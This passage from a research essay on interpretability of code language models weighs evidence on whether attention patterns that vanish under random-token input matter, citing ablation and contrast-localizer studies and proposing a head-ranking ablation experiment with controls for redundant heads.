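Fixing random heads did more damage than removing the least variable heads, even though both selections took the same number of heads from each layer. This supports the idea behind the noise task, since it suggests that changes in a head's pattern can matter more than everything the least variable heads do. But the least variable heads still had some use. After further training on a task of recalling pairs of items, the model with fixed patterns answered 54.4% of questions correctly with 64 pairs in the input, while models with ordinary attention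 or with heads removed scored between 26.2% and 29.0%.

How much a head's pattern varied also helped predict how much performance dropped immediately when the pattern was held fixed. The rank correlation was 0.54 after adjusting for the head's layer and how widely it spread its attention. A measure of the head's influence on the vectors passed between layers predicted the drop better, as we would expect if the drop depends on more than the pattern. But Li and colleagues measured variation between ordinary texts, so a head that produces the same squares on most texts and loses them only under noise could still rank among the least variable.

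The result also depends on which layers the heads are in. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) found that removing attention from the top 30% of a language model's layers sometimes had only a small effect, while removing it from earlier layers did much more damage. In models that process both images and text, *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) found that replacing attention scores in selected layers with preset patterns or random noise did not reduce performance. If the squares were in layers like these, the model could produce them reliably even if its output did not depend on them.

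### Parts chosen by comparing sentences with non-words

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing test of whether comparing a model's activity on text and on noise finds important parts of the model. The group adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain by comparing brain activity during sentences and meaningless strings. They gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and looked for units that were much more active on the sentences. A unit here is one entry in a layer's output vector, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector has 131,072 units.

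In ten models, the group set the most language-selective units to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random units. Removing only 0.125% of units, or about 164 in the example, reduced scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% of the selective units gone, Mistral-7B completed "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the group removed random units instead.

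This shows that a broad contrast between real and meaningless input can identify parts that a model needs. But the units aren't attention heads, and the researchers selected them by how active they were rather than by the shape of a pattern. The random units also weren't matched for size of activity, so some of the extra damage may have come from removing unusually large values, whatever they represented. The damage was too general to show what any particular unit does.

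More specific contrasts have been less successful. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 16 models. They looked for social reasoning units by comparing ten stories about people's false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and for mathematics units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing the top 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units reduced performance the most. The units selected for mathematics also mattered more to the social tasks than those selected for social reasoning.

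The two studies may differ partly because ten stories per condition is far fewer than 240 sentences, and Jamaa and colleagues themselves call for broader sets of examples. But we would also expect the difference if a broad contrast mostly finds parts that the model needs for almost any text. Java and random tokens differ at least as much as sentences and non-words, so a noise contrast could find important heads without showing that they do anything specific to squares or program structure.

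Researchers can narrow the contrast without changing the topic of the text. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units by comparing grammatical sentences with matching ungrammatical ones, and separately searched the outputs of attention modules. A version for Java could compare working programs with copies that have one misplaced bracket.

### An ablation test of the noise contrast

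To test whether patterns that vanish under noise matter, researchers could rank heads by how much their patterns change between Java and random tokens, then remove the highest-ranked heads while the model performs real tasks. Comparing the patterns weight by weight would be a poor way to rank them, because two Java files with squares in different places might differ as much as Java and noise. Katzy and colleagues' clusters offer an alternative. For head $h$, a score could be

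$$N_h=\tfrac12\sum_k\left|p_{hk}-q_{hk}\right|,$$

where $p_{hk}$ is the share of its Java patterns in cluster $k$ and $q_{hk}$ is the share of its random-token patterns there. Patterns that the clustering leaves unassigned count as a cluster of their own. The score is 0 if the shares are the same on both inputs and 1 if no cluster contains patterns from both. A head with 40% squares and 60% stripes on Java, and 90% stripes and 10% unassigned patterns on noise, would score 0.4. The score is only as good as the clusters, so they would first have to pass the checks described earlier.

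The researchers would then compare three groups of equal size: the heads that change most, the heads that change least, and randomly chosen heads. Each group should contain the same number of heads from every layer, since attention matters more in some layers. They could test the groups on the ten real-code tasks, using different files from those used for the ranking. Measuring the probability of the correct token would detect effects too small to change the model's answer.

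Zeroing heads would show whether those whose patterns change most under noise affect the output more than those whose patterns persist. If removing the persistent heads did just as much damage, a pattern's disappearance under noise would not show that its head matters more to the output, even if it identified heads that respond to the input.

Fixing each head's pattern at its average over Java files would show whether the model uses the variation. Persistent heads' patterns hardly vary, so fixing them can't do much harm, which partly determines the result of comparing them with other heads. A fairer comparison would use heads that vary equally between Java files but behave differently under noise. For example, one head might lose its squares on random tokens, while another still produces stripes at positions that depend on the input. If fixing the first kind did more damage, the noise task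 would have provided information that the Java files alone could not.

Even this experiment would test whole heads, whereas Katzy and colleagues' suggestion was about squares. The researchers could test a square directly by setting only the attention weights inside it to zero and rescaling the rest of each row to sum to one. As a control, they would remove the same amount of weight from tokens outside the square. If only the first change harmed the predictions, the model would be using information the head takes from tokens through the square.

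### Redundant heads

If removing a head doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that its attention pattern is incidental. When two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, but removing both does serious damage. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance therefore depends on which other heads are present. They also warn of backup heads, which become active only after others are removed.

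Katzy and colleagues similarly suggest that their results come from competition between several circuits, or groups of components that work together, to produce the answer. Removing a few heads might let a better circuit win, and the collapse might come when the last working circuit breaks. The experiment doesn't identify the circuits, and they say this explanation needs more research.

Removing heads in groups helps with redundancy but biases the comparison towards the noise contrast. Suppose three of the 720 heads in the smallest code model do the same job, and all three lose their squares under noise. A group chosen by the noise contrast would probably include all three, so removing it would eliminate the function. A random group of 72 heads would include all three only about once in 1,000 draws. The chosen group could therefore do more damage even if none of its heads were individually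 more important than a random head. To correct for this, the random groups should also be built from sets of heads with similar patterns. Removing heads one at a time as well would show how much of the damage depends on removing them together.

Zeroing a head's output may also give later layers vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Predictions could then fail even if the head carried no useful information. Replacing the output with its average over Java files reduces this risk. Unlike fixing the pattern, it also removes the head's information about the current program.

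Researchers could look for compensation by recording the remaining heads' patterns after each removal. If another head started to produce squares in the same places, compensation would probably explain why the removal did no damage. If no other head's pattern changed and the predictions stayed the same, the squares were more likely unnecessary for that task, although the result would look the same if another head had been performing the same function all along.
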